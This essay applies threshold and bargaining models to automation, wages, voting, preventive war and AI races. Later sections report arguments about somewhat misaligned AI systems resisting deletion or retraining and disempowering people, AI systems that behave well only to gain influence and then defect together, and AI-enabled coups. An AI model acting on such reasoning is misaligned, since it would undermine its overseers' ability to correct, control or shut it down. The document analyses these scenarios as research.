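Most jobs consist of several tasks, and doing most of them well may be worth little if one is done badly. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) takes its name from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Its model multiplies together the quality of every task in a production process, so one bad task lowers the value of all the others, and two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. In the model, with ten tasks and a third of the firm's income going to its equipment, workers who are 1 percent better earn about 16 percent more. Firms with good workers in most tasks also offer the most for a good worker in the remaining one.

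*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to machines. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others, and because the qualities multiply, that extra care is worth more than before. In a small example built on the paper's assumptions, a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks. Each task's quality is the hours spent on it divided by two, which is 1 here, and the value of the output is the four qualities multiplied together, also 1. A machine that costs nothing to run can do any task at some other quality. The firm divides the tasks between the worker and the machine to get the most output.

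| Machine quality | Tasks left to the worker | Output with the worker | Output from machines alone | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 172 | 150 | 21 |
| 4 | 0 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The last column is the most the firm would pay to keep the worker. It keeps rising long after the machine has become as good as the worker originally was, because a worker who spends eight hours on one task produces a quality of 4, which the machine has to match. If machine quality doubled every year, the worker's value would rise ninefold during the 19 months it took the machine to go from 1 to 3, then fall to zero within the next five months.

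The example exaggerates the peak, because the quality of most work does not keep rising in proportion to the time spent on it. Suppose a worker's quality cannot exceed 2, however long they spend on a task. The worker's value then peaks at 4, and the last two tasks pass to the machine at the same moment, when its quality reaches 2. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even when machines improve smoothly. An AI system that depended on people for a few essential jobs would have the same reason as this firm to value those people highly until it could do without them.

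Firms may also delay automating for financial reasons. Imas supposes that automating a task costs $10 million. If a firm pays 100 workers a total of $10 million a year, automating one of their 20 equally long tasks saves at most $500,000 a year, so recovering the cost takes at least 20 years. If only one task remains, automating it saves the whole payroll and pays for itself in a year. One reader of the essay concluded that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". Imas worries more about jobs with only a few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, than about management consulting, where AI can help with many tasks but somebody still has to do the rest.

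People can even lose tasks that they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies work that passes through a sequence of steps. Suppose AI does steps one and three for $1 each, a person does step two for $4, and briefing AI and checking its work costs $3 each time it starts work. This division costs $12. If AI does all three steps in a row, the firm pays for briefing and checking only once, so it saves money as soon as AI's cost for step two falls below $7, even though the person does that step for $4. Demirer and colleagues find that existing AI use fits their theory, since AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones.

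### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the economy. In one version of their formula, two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂ produce a total of

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If two tasks each have an output of 2, the total is 1. Making the first task's output infinite raises the total only to 2, because the second task still limits it. Tasks that limit the total in this way are called weak links.

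Jones and Tonetti project US growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would rise slowly for decades and then explode around 2060, when machines took over the last weak links. These dates depend on rough estimates of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic.

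Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the last weak links will be automated much sooner. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. An economy doubles in a little under six years at 13 percent and in less than three at 30 percent. The four-year doubling that Christiano uses to mark a takeoff falls between the two. Neither side has shown how hard the last tasks will be to automate.

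Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may also delay the benefits of AI while bringing the dangers forward, because producing something requires every link to work but causing great damage may require breaking only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software could not run the economy, but somebody might use it to attack the financial system.

What happens to wages before the last task goes depends on how much machinery there is. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, consider an economy with ten times as much capital as labour, measured by how much of a task each can do, and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. If f is the share of tasks that machines can do, output per worker and the wage are

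Y = (f⁵ / 10,000 + (1 − f)⁵)^(−1/4) and w = ((1 − f) × Y)⁵

until f reaches 10/11, or about 91 percent. Beyond that point, some people compete with machines for the same tasks, and the wage stays at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 85% | 6.0 |
| 88% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% and above | 1.0 |

If machines became able to do another one percent of tasks each year, wages would rise for 82 years and then fall by 85 percent over the next nine. Output per worker would keep growing during the fall, from about 8 to 11, and the gains would go to the owners of the machines.

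The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but real economies would build more. When machines can do 91 percent of tasks, an economy needs ten units of capital per worker to keep labour scarce, and at 99 percent it needs 99. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. In one of their scenarios, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover once investment catches up. If enough tasks always remain beyond machines, wages can rise forever. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. Societies could slow this by reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge.

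Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also considers a world where AI can do all economically valuable work. In that world, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If a computer can do an hour of someone's work for $2, nobody will pay much more than $2 for it. Labour's share of national income tends to zero, which might also weaken workers politically. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could end up too low to live on, although average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. Workers in that position would depend heavily on any shares they owned or public support they received.

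### Chess teams

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which both players could consult a computer, and he played the first against Veselin Topalov in 1998. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Programs had roughly caught up with the best human players by then, so for a time a person and a program together were stronger than either alone.

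Nobody kept ratings for teams of a person and a program, so there is no firm date for when the person stopped adding something. By the mid-2010s, programs were several hundred Elo points above any human, and a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. Today nearly every game at the top level of correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, ends in a draw. A reasonable guess is that people added something for about a decade. Their contribution seems to have declined gradually, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Chess also has no essential task that only a person can do, so the O-ring model gives no reason to expect the human partner's value to have peaked just before it disappeared.

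Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, uses chess to argue that replacement can be sudden. In the passage, reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), computers gain 50 Elo points a year, and a grandmaster goes from winning 90 percent of games in 2000 to losing 90 percent ten years later. But a swing that large takes about 760 points, which at 50 points a year is 15 years, not ten. After ten years, the grandmaster would still be scoring about a third of the points. The change is fast compared with the decades before it, but a professional player would have had years of worsening results as a warning.

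### Horses

Conffab's *Horses* (2025) reproduces the other half of Andy Jones's argument. Engines improved by about 20 percent a decade from 1700, with no noticeable effect on horses for the first 120 years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. At that rate, engines improved by only 44 percent over those 20 years.

The figures usually quoted from American farm statistics show a longer decline. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at about 26 million around 1915, then fell to about 19 million by 1930, under 8 million by 1950 and 3 million by 1960. It fell by roughly 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, and by nearly 90 percent in the 45 or so years after the peak. Each farmer may have replaced a team of horses in a single season, when the price of a tractor made it worthwhile, but the national total fell gradually because farms differed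 in size, terrain and access to credit.

Before that, horses had gone through something like the O-ring pattern. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, yet the number of horses grew, because goods still had to get to and from the station and steam engines were useless for those short trips. A horse dealer in 1910 could have pointed to two centuries of better engines and more horses. Lorries later did both parts of the journey, and the number of horses went into a long decline.

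### Employment

Conffab's page also describes a chart of technical questions asked by staff at Anthropic. The number that colleagues answered fell gradually from mid-2024 to mid-2025, while the number that AI answered rose sharply from October 2024 and overtook the human total by early 2025. Much of the AI's growth evidently came from questions that staff would not have asked a colleague. The chart covers only one company, which probably adopted AI early because it sells it.

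Broader evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to employment in less exposed jobs. The fall took nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT and affected one age group in some occupations, so the change had been gradual up to that point. Young workers may be losing ground because they do the more routine parts of a job, while experienced colleagues benefit from handing those parts to AI. Employers could also have other reasons to cut junior hiring, such as high interest rates or earlier overhiring.

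If the O-ring model is right, employment would stay healthy and pay would keep rising for experienced workers until shortly before both fell, so neither would be a good indicator of how close the last tasks are to automation. The number of essential tasks in a job that AI still can't do would be a better one. By that measure, trucking would provide an earlier test of the model than law or consulting, since most of a long-haul driver's job is a single task.

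## When does a small change in strength overturn a bargain?

The last worker in an almost fully automated firm may be worth a great deal to it, but the worker's share of that value depends on a bargain. The terms between companies and their suppliers, within governing coalitions, and between rival states also depend on what each party could do without the others. When one side's alternative to the bargain improves a little, the terms may shift a little, stay the same, or collapse.

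Suppose a potter and a workshop owner can earn 100 a day together and nothing apart, and they split it evenly. Then another workshop offers the potter a job that pays 20 a day. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that, in a simple case like this, gives each side what it could earn without the deal and divides the rest equally. The potter now gets 20 plus half of the remaining 80, which makes 60. Each extra unit the other job pays adds half a unit to the potter's share.

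In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton called this use of Nash's solution naive. They argued that the other job doesn't affect the deal unless the potter would actually leave for it, an idea economists now call the outside option principle.

| Other job pays | Potter's share, by Nash's solution | Potter's share, by the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
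| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the principle, the potter's share stays the same until the other offer reaches 50, then rises one for one. The share doesn't jump at that point, since it is only one unit higher at an offer of 51 than at 49. When the offer passes 100, the two stop working together, but neither income jumps, because the owner was already keeping almost nothing and the potter's new job pays almost the same. The sudden change falls on other people, such as the workshop's customers. Anyone who judged the potter's position by the potter's pay would also have missed the other offer's rise from 0 to 50.

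The principle comes from a model in which the two sides take turns making offers and neither likes waiting. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set it out. Let each side value tomorrow's money at δ times today's. Whoever makes the offer keeps a share x and leaves 1 − x. The other side could refuse and make the same demand tomorrow, which is worth δx today, so it accepts if

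1 − x = δx, or x = 1 / (1 + δ)

At δ = 0.99, whoever makes the first offer gets 50.25 out of 100, and this advantage disappears as the delay between offers shrinks. The potter's threat to leave for 40 does not change the owner's offer, because the potter would be giving up about 50. If the potter can get 60 elsewhere, the owner offers 60 and has no reason to offer more.

The effect of a fallback depends on whether the potter can use it while still negotiating. If a union pays strikers 40 a day, the potter can collect that without giving up on a deal, so Nash's formula applies and their share rises to 70. Taking a job elsewhere that pays 40 would end the negotiation, so having that option doesn't raise their share.

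Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the principle in an experiment and reported that it predicted the results well compared with the conventional method. Its theoretical support is weaker. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who faces two buyers. If the buyers value the goods at 100 and 40, the principle implies a price of 50, but they find that patient, rational players could settle on any price from 50 to 100, sometimes after a costly delay. The result also depends on when a bargainer can walk out. If a bargainer can leave just after the other side refuses an offer, as in a quick telephone deal, "this is my final offer" may or may not be believable, and the model no longer predicts a single outcome.

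Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a bargain whose outcome does jump. In it, each day of delay costs each side a fixed sum instead of a proportion of what they are dividing. If a day costs the potter 1.00 and the owner 1.01, a potter who makes the first offer gets all 100. If the costs are swapped, the same potter gets 1. This happens because every exchange of refusals costs one side 0.01 more than the other, and nothing limits the number of exchanges. But at that rate it would take 10,000 exchanges to reduce the weaker side's share from 100 to nothing. Only bargainers who looked that far ahead and knew each other's costs to the penny would reach this result.

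### Votes

Voting produces jumps without any such foresight, because a proposal either passes or fails. When six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had 6 percent of the votes but no power over the outcome. It could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

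The other five countries could vote for or against in 32 different combinations. Luxembourg's vote would have decided the outcome in none of them under the actual rule, in six if the rule had required 11 votes, and in four if it had required 13. If Belgium had received three votes instead of two under the actual rule, Luxembourg would have decided the outcome in three, even though its own number of votes is the same in all these cases.

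This applied to proposals from the Commission, the Community's executive. On some other matters the treaty also required four countries to vote in favour, so Luxembourg could be the fourth alongside the three largest. Where the rules required unanimity, it had a veto.

Shareholders can be in a similar position. If three people own 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company, any two of them can outvote the third, so the smallest owner has as much voting power as either of the others. If one of the large owners then buys 2 percent of the company from the other, that owner has 51 percent and can win any majority vote alone.

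### Why a rising power can provoke a war

War is destructive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). If a war would destroy 20 percent of the disputed resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each side would get 40 percent of the original resources on average by fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

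In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave one explanation of why rivals fight anyway, which Robert Powell developed in 2006. The deal has to last, but a state that grows stronger will want to renegotiate it. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight before its own chances of winning get worse.

Suppose two states must divide one unit of something valuable, such as oilfield income, this year and another unit next year. If they go to war, the winner takes everything that remains and each side loses 0.1 units. The rising state has a 10 percent chance of winning now and a better chance next year. The declining state makes the offers. This is the best case for peace, because if that state still prefers war, no deal can satisfy it.

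Call the rising state's odds p₁ this year and p₂ next year, its cost of war a, and the declining state's cost b. Next year the rising state will accept nothing less than p₂ − a, which is what it could expect from fighting. That leaves the declining state 1 − p₂ + a. This year the declining state can take at most the whole unit, so peace is worth at most 2 − p₂ + a to it. Fighting now is worth 2(1 − p₁) − b. War is the better choice for the declining state if

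p₂ − 2p₁ > a + b

In words, war breaks out if the rising side's later odds, minus twice its present odds, exceed the total cost of war.

| Rising side's odds | Peace is worth, to the declining side | War now is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% now, 30% next year | 1.8 | 1.7 | Peace |
| 10% now, 50% next year | 1.6 | 1.7 | War |

With total costs of 0.2, the dividing line is 40 percent. The declining side keeps the peace if it expects its rival's odds to reach 39 percent, but attacks if it expects them to reach 41 percent. A two-point difference in the forecast is enough to start a war before the rival has become any stronger.

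In the second case, war leaves the declining state with 1.7 and the rising state with 0.1. Both would do better if the rising state promised to take only 0.25 next year and kept its promise, which would leave it with 0.25 and its rival with 1.75. But next year it could get 0.4 by threatening to fight, and nobody could hold it to the promise. Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem.

The rising state could also keep the peace by paying its rival in advance. If it had savings and handed over 0.2 this year, the rival would get 1.8 from peace, more than from war, and the rising state would still keep 0.2, twice what it would get from war. Peace fails when power shifts faster than the rising side can compensate the other for the loss, so a poor state with a promising weapons programme is more dangerous in this respect than a rich one.

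The rate of change therefore matters as well as its size. If the example runs for three years, the winner of an early war collects three units instead of two, which makes attacking more attractive. Suppose the rising state's odds of winning start at 10 percent and end at 50 percent. If they reach 50 percent after one year, peace requires war to cost the two sides at least 0.7 in total. If they reach 30 percent after one year and 50 percent after two, peace requires only 0.3. Slower change can protect a settlement even if the final balance of power is the same, but it does not guarantee one, because costs of 0.2 would be too low in both cases.

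The formula also implies that a side that already has a 40 percent chance of winning can't provoke a war in the two-year example, however strong it becomes, because its rival has too little to gain from fighting now. The danger comes from a weak side that is about to become strong. At the highest decisiveness considered for battles, the chance of winning depends so steeply on strength that it rises from 10 to 50 percent when a side goes from 93 percent of its rival's strength to parity. A modest gain in weapons could then shift the odds enough to break the peace.

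Salib and Goldstein cite the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as wars arguably caused by fear of a rival's growing strength. In 1914, some German leaders worried that within a few years Russia would be too strong to fight. But they had other motives, and historians still argue about how much this fear mattered. Such shifts in power don't always lead to war, since Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without fighting.

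### Striking a rival's AI project

Preventive war over AI, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list among the risks of racing, would follow the same logic. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. Some Americans argue that the United States must build it first because it will give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that premise for the sake of argument and point out that China and Russia could accept it too and attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded.

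They see three ways for the United States to race without much risk of this. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. It might keep the project secret, but the project's use of electricity, chips and researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they could win, which would require a very close race that left no time for safety.

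Spying may not solve this problem either. If rivals can steal the research, the United States gains no lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that putting a project in one place to protect it from spies makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The obvious objection is that bombing a nuclear power's laboratories is extremely dangerous. They reply that an attacker might expect to keep the conflict limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and might prefer the risk of escalation to the certainty of losing its security. In the two-year formula, whether a strike is justified depends heavily on that risk. Suppose each side would lose five years' worth of everything in dispute in a nuclear exchange. If the attacker thinks a strike has a 2 percent chance of causing one, the expected loss to the two sides together is 0.2 years' worth,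 and a rise in the rival's strength from 10 to 50 percent is enough to justify the strike. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is one year's worth, and no rise would justify it. Leaders would have little basis for choosing between those estimates.

An attacker would also need to believe that the rival's project was going to succeed, that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence, and that a strike would do more than delay the project. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. Copying an AI model is much easier than rebuilding a reactor, although the attacker could still destroy the chips needed to run the model. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly attacked the leader, but the players did not face the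 consequences of a real attack.

Katzke and Futerman, like Christiano, think gradual progress makes a decisive advantage unlikely. But they also say that if rivals could see early on that a project would eventually give its owner such an advantage, they could interfere before it did. So a slow, visible rise gives a rival time to catch up or negotiate, but also time to prepare an attack. In the three-year example, the slow rise still led to war when the losses from war were small enough, because the declining side could see where the rise would end.

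Whether states would agree not to race depends on what each expects of the other. Advocates of racing tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a game in which each state gets 3 if both hold back, but a state that races alone gets 4. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence make holding back the better choice for a state that expects its rival to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0.

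With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than one chance in nine that its rival will too. If the prize for racing alone rises from 2 to 9, it needs to think the chance is above one half. At 10, it would need to be certain. The confidence a state needs rises smoothly with the prize, but its decision flips when its actual confidence falls below that level. A single intelligence report could end the restraint of two states that would both have preferred to continue.

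In another of their examples, the United States similarly compares two risks. It believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, but it would stop if it revised the second figure to 9 percent. Nobody can estimate either probability to within a few points.

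Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to build confidence in it. They expect inspectors to tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI. That may be too optimistic, since the most capable AI systems so far have come from companies that sell them to the public, and the same data centres can be used for both. If inspectors couldn't tell the difference, each government would have to guess what the other was building, which is what the agreement is meant to prevent.

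### Could rights for AI systems keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein extend the commitment problem to people and AI systems. They consider systems that are somewhat misaligned, can reason strategically, and are powerful enough to threaten people but not certain to win a conflict. Under current law such a system is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to delete or retrain it if it pursues the wrong goals. The system has reason to prevent that, and because the police and government would support the developer, it might have to disempower people in general to succeed.

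In one illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. A pact not to attack would not help, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

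A promise not to delete AI systems, while still making them work for people, would succeed only if people gave up more than 1,000, so that the AI system prefers to obey, and still got more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. If a lone attacker's payoff is 5,000, any concession between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. If the payoff is 4,100, the concession must be between 1,000 and 1,100. The range shrinks steadily as the assumed payoff falls, and at 4,000 or below no concession works. Nobody can estimate such payoffs closely enough to know whether they are above or below that threshold.

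People could also withdraw the promise, and they would have more reason to if they expected AI systems to grow stronger. Like the declining state, they would be tempted to act while they could still win.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much like those of companies. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

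They say that giving less weight to later gains would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But that depends on how much less weight later gains get. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the value of attacking. Trade is the better choice in this example only if each trade loses less than 0.06 percent of the value of the one before. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within a year might not meet that condition.

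Trade does not remove the temptation to strike first, either. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome with these rights in place, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each has reason to stay peaceful only when it sees at least an even chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough.

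Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries reach a similar conclusion. A well-known exception is 1914, when Europe's major powers went to war despite trading heavily with one another.

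The most serious objection, which Salib and Goldstein discuss at length, is that an AI system could use its income to become more powerful. In the two-year example, losing the benefits of trade would add to the cost of war. If this raised the total cost from 0.2 to 0.35, a rise in the AI system's chance of winning from 10 to 50 percent would no longer lead to war. But if its income raised its later chance to 60 percent, war would break out after all. Rights help only if they add more to the cost of fighting than to the shift in power. They also would not restrain an AI system that no longer needs people, since it would have no trade to lose.

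Salib and Goldstein answer that in their model conflict is practically certain unless AI systems have rights, so granting rights can at worst postpone it. They concede that the postponed conflict could be more destructive, because the AI system might by then be able to win easily. Their answer also depends on modeling the starting point as a prisoner's dilemma, and they accept that a different game might describe it. If people and AI systems would have stayed at peace anyway, rights that made the AI systems richer could add to the danger.

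To slow the shift in power, they suggest giving AI systems duties along with rights. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they use computing power. People could also give an AI system more to lose from war, for example with a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if the system attacked. These measures would address the commitment problem more directly than trade does, but a court can fine an AI system only while people still have the power to collect the fine.

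They would rather grant the rights too early than too late, because giving rights to weak systems that people could exploit instead would show that people meant to cooperate. They address the worry that the rights would be hard to take back, creating a point of no return, by arguing that people would unite to override the rights if an AI system did something terrible. An AI system capable of strategic reasoning could reach the same conclusion, and would have reason to doubt how much the rights were worth.

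## Why do people change sides all at once, and could AI systems do so?

Two states bargaining over territory can watch each other, but a ruler needs the cooperation of thousands of people who also watch one another. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people might seize power with advanced AI, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. A ruler can replace people who stop cooperating one at a time, but will probably fall if most of them stop in the same week, even if few have changed their opinion of him.

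In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) shows how small the cause of a sudden change in a crowd's behavior can be. He imagines 100 people milling around a square, each with a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

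Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

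That example needs an unbroken chain of thresholds, so he also tried a bell curve. Let F(r) be the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below r. If a share r is rioting now, the share rioting in the next round is F(r), and the riot stops growing when

F(r) = r

Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the spread (the standard deviation). As the spread increases, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. At a spread of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. His formula also shows how the riot grows from round to round on either side of that point:

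| Round | Rioters, spread of 12 | Rioters, spread of 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 | 14 |
| 17 | 4 | 31 |
| 19 | 4 | 100 |

After five rounds, a police officer in the square could hardly tell which crowd was which.

Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and random groups of 100 gather. Granovetter calculates that 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody who would follow. So just over half the crowds produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city could produce dozens.

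### One tipping level

People in Granovetter's square can see how many others have joined, but conspirators often have to choose a side before they know. Suppose a coup succeeds if at least a certain share of the army's officers join it. An officer who joins a successful coup gains 1, and an officer who joins a failed one loses 3. If all the officers know exactly what share the coup needs, each should join if the others will and stay loyal if they won't. Everyone joining and everyone staying loyal are both stable outcomes, and the theory doesn't predict which will happen.

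*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) analyses what happens when each person has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the situation. Often only one outcome is then possible. An officer who thinks the ruler is weak enough to fall to one rebel will join a revolt whatever the others do. An officer with a slightly higher estimate of the ruler's strength knows that some colleagues probably have that lowest estimate and will join, so he has more reason to join too. The same reasoning then applies to officers with slightly higher estimates again. Officers who think the ruler could survive a revolt by the whole army will stay loyal, which gives those with slightly lower estimates a reason to stay loyal too. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single estimate of the ruler's strength, and officers join if their own estimate is below it and stay loyal if it is above.

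An officer exactly at that level can't tell whether most colleagues have higher or lower estimates. When the errors are tiny, he should treat every possible share of joiners, from none to all, as equally likely. If the coup needs a share s of the officers, he then thinks it has a 1 − s chance of succeeding, and he joins if

(1 − s) × 1 > s × 3

which means s must be below one quarter. If the coup needs 26 percent of the officers, almost nobody joins. If it needs 24 percent, almost everybody does. A ruler could therefore grow weaker for years, with the share needed falling from 60 percent to 26, and face no revolt until the last small loss of strength.

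The result that there is a single tipping level depends on people relying mainly on private information. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* gives the example of market prices, which everyone can see and which combine what individuals know. As private information becomes more accurate, prices do too, and the single tipping level can disappear. People may then act on how they expect everyone else to interpret the public signal.

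### Coups

A radio broadcast is a public signal of this kind, which helps explain why coup plotters try to seize the radio station. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the other officers do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, people on the ground struggle to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. An officer may therefore support whichever side seems likely to win, whatever his own views.

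So coup plotters need to make their victory look inevitable, and they need every officer to know that the others have seen the same signs. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union included the heads of the army and the KGB. But their acting president's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the state news showed Boris Yeltsin denouncing them from the top of a tank. The coup collapsed within three days, although the plotters commanded far more soldiers than Yeltsin at the start.

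In *When Coups Win*, Capozza explains the failure rate differently. Plotters choose when to act, and they act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of how strong the regimes are. He also argues that arms, command and closeness to the centre of power determine whose support matters, so a large mob cannot replace a few well-placed officers. This qualifies Granovetter's model, in which every person counts equally.

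Forethought worries that AI could remove the need for coordination. If a head of state had robot soldiers that obeyed only him, he would no longer depend on thousands of officers each expecting the others to obey. This would require AI far more advanced than today's and armies willing to deploy it. Forethought adds that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so the robots might not need to replace the whole army.

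### Why 1989 surprised everyone

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why almost nobody predicted the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Many people who disliked their government pretended to support it because open opposition was risky. Kuran calls this preference falsification. Each person had a threshold, the level of public opposition at which they would stop pretending, but nobody could observe anyone else's threshold, and many people may not have known their own.

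The government, the opposition and foreign intelligence services could therefore all see how many people were protesting, but not how many more would join if the protests grew. In Leipzig, the Monday demonstrations grew from several thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October and perhaps 300,000 two weeks later. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. When pollsters later asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution, about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

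Kuran acknowledges that protest had become safer for millions of people at once, because Mikhail Gorbachev had signalled that Soviet troops would not rescue the region's governments. But to predict what would follow, an observer would still have needed to know everyone's thresholds. Kuran also warns that revolutions look inevitable afterwards, partly because people who had kept quiet then have reason to say they were always opposed.

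### AI systems that fail or defect together

Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes a gradual and a sudden way people could lose control of AI. In the sudden one, some AI systems have come to seek influence, and they behave well because good behaviour earns them more of it. As people hand over more work to these systems, they become unable to recover if many of the systems fail at once. The systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they could keep their influence without human approval. He expects the trigger to be a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, the disruption puts others in conditions they were not trained for, and the failures spread. He calls this a correlated automation failure.

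His account combines systems that break down together with systems that turn against people together. Systems can break down together without any shared goal, communication or planning. Suppose 1,000 systems each fail on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail every day and people get used to repairing them. If all 1,000 are copies with the same flaw, they might all work for 99 days and all fail on the hundredth, with the same average failure rate. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, most of which had been running normally minutes earlier.

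Turning against people together requires more. Each system must expect to gain from it, which usually means the systems have compatible goals. Copies of one model don't necessarily have such goals, since two copies of a chess program will each try to beat the other. Each system also needs a reason to expect the others to act. They could communicate, but copies might also predict one another without doing so, just as Morris and Shin's players coordinate without talking.

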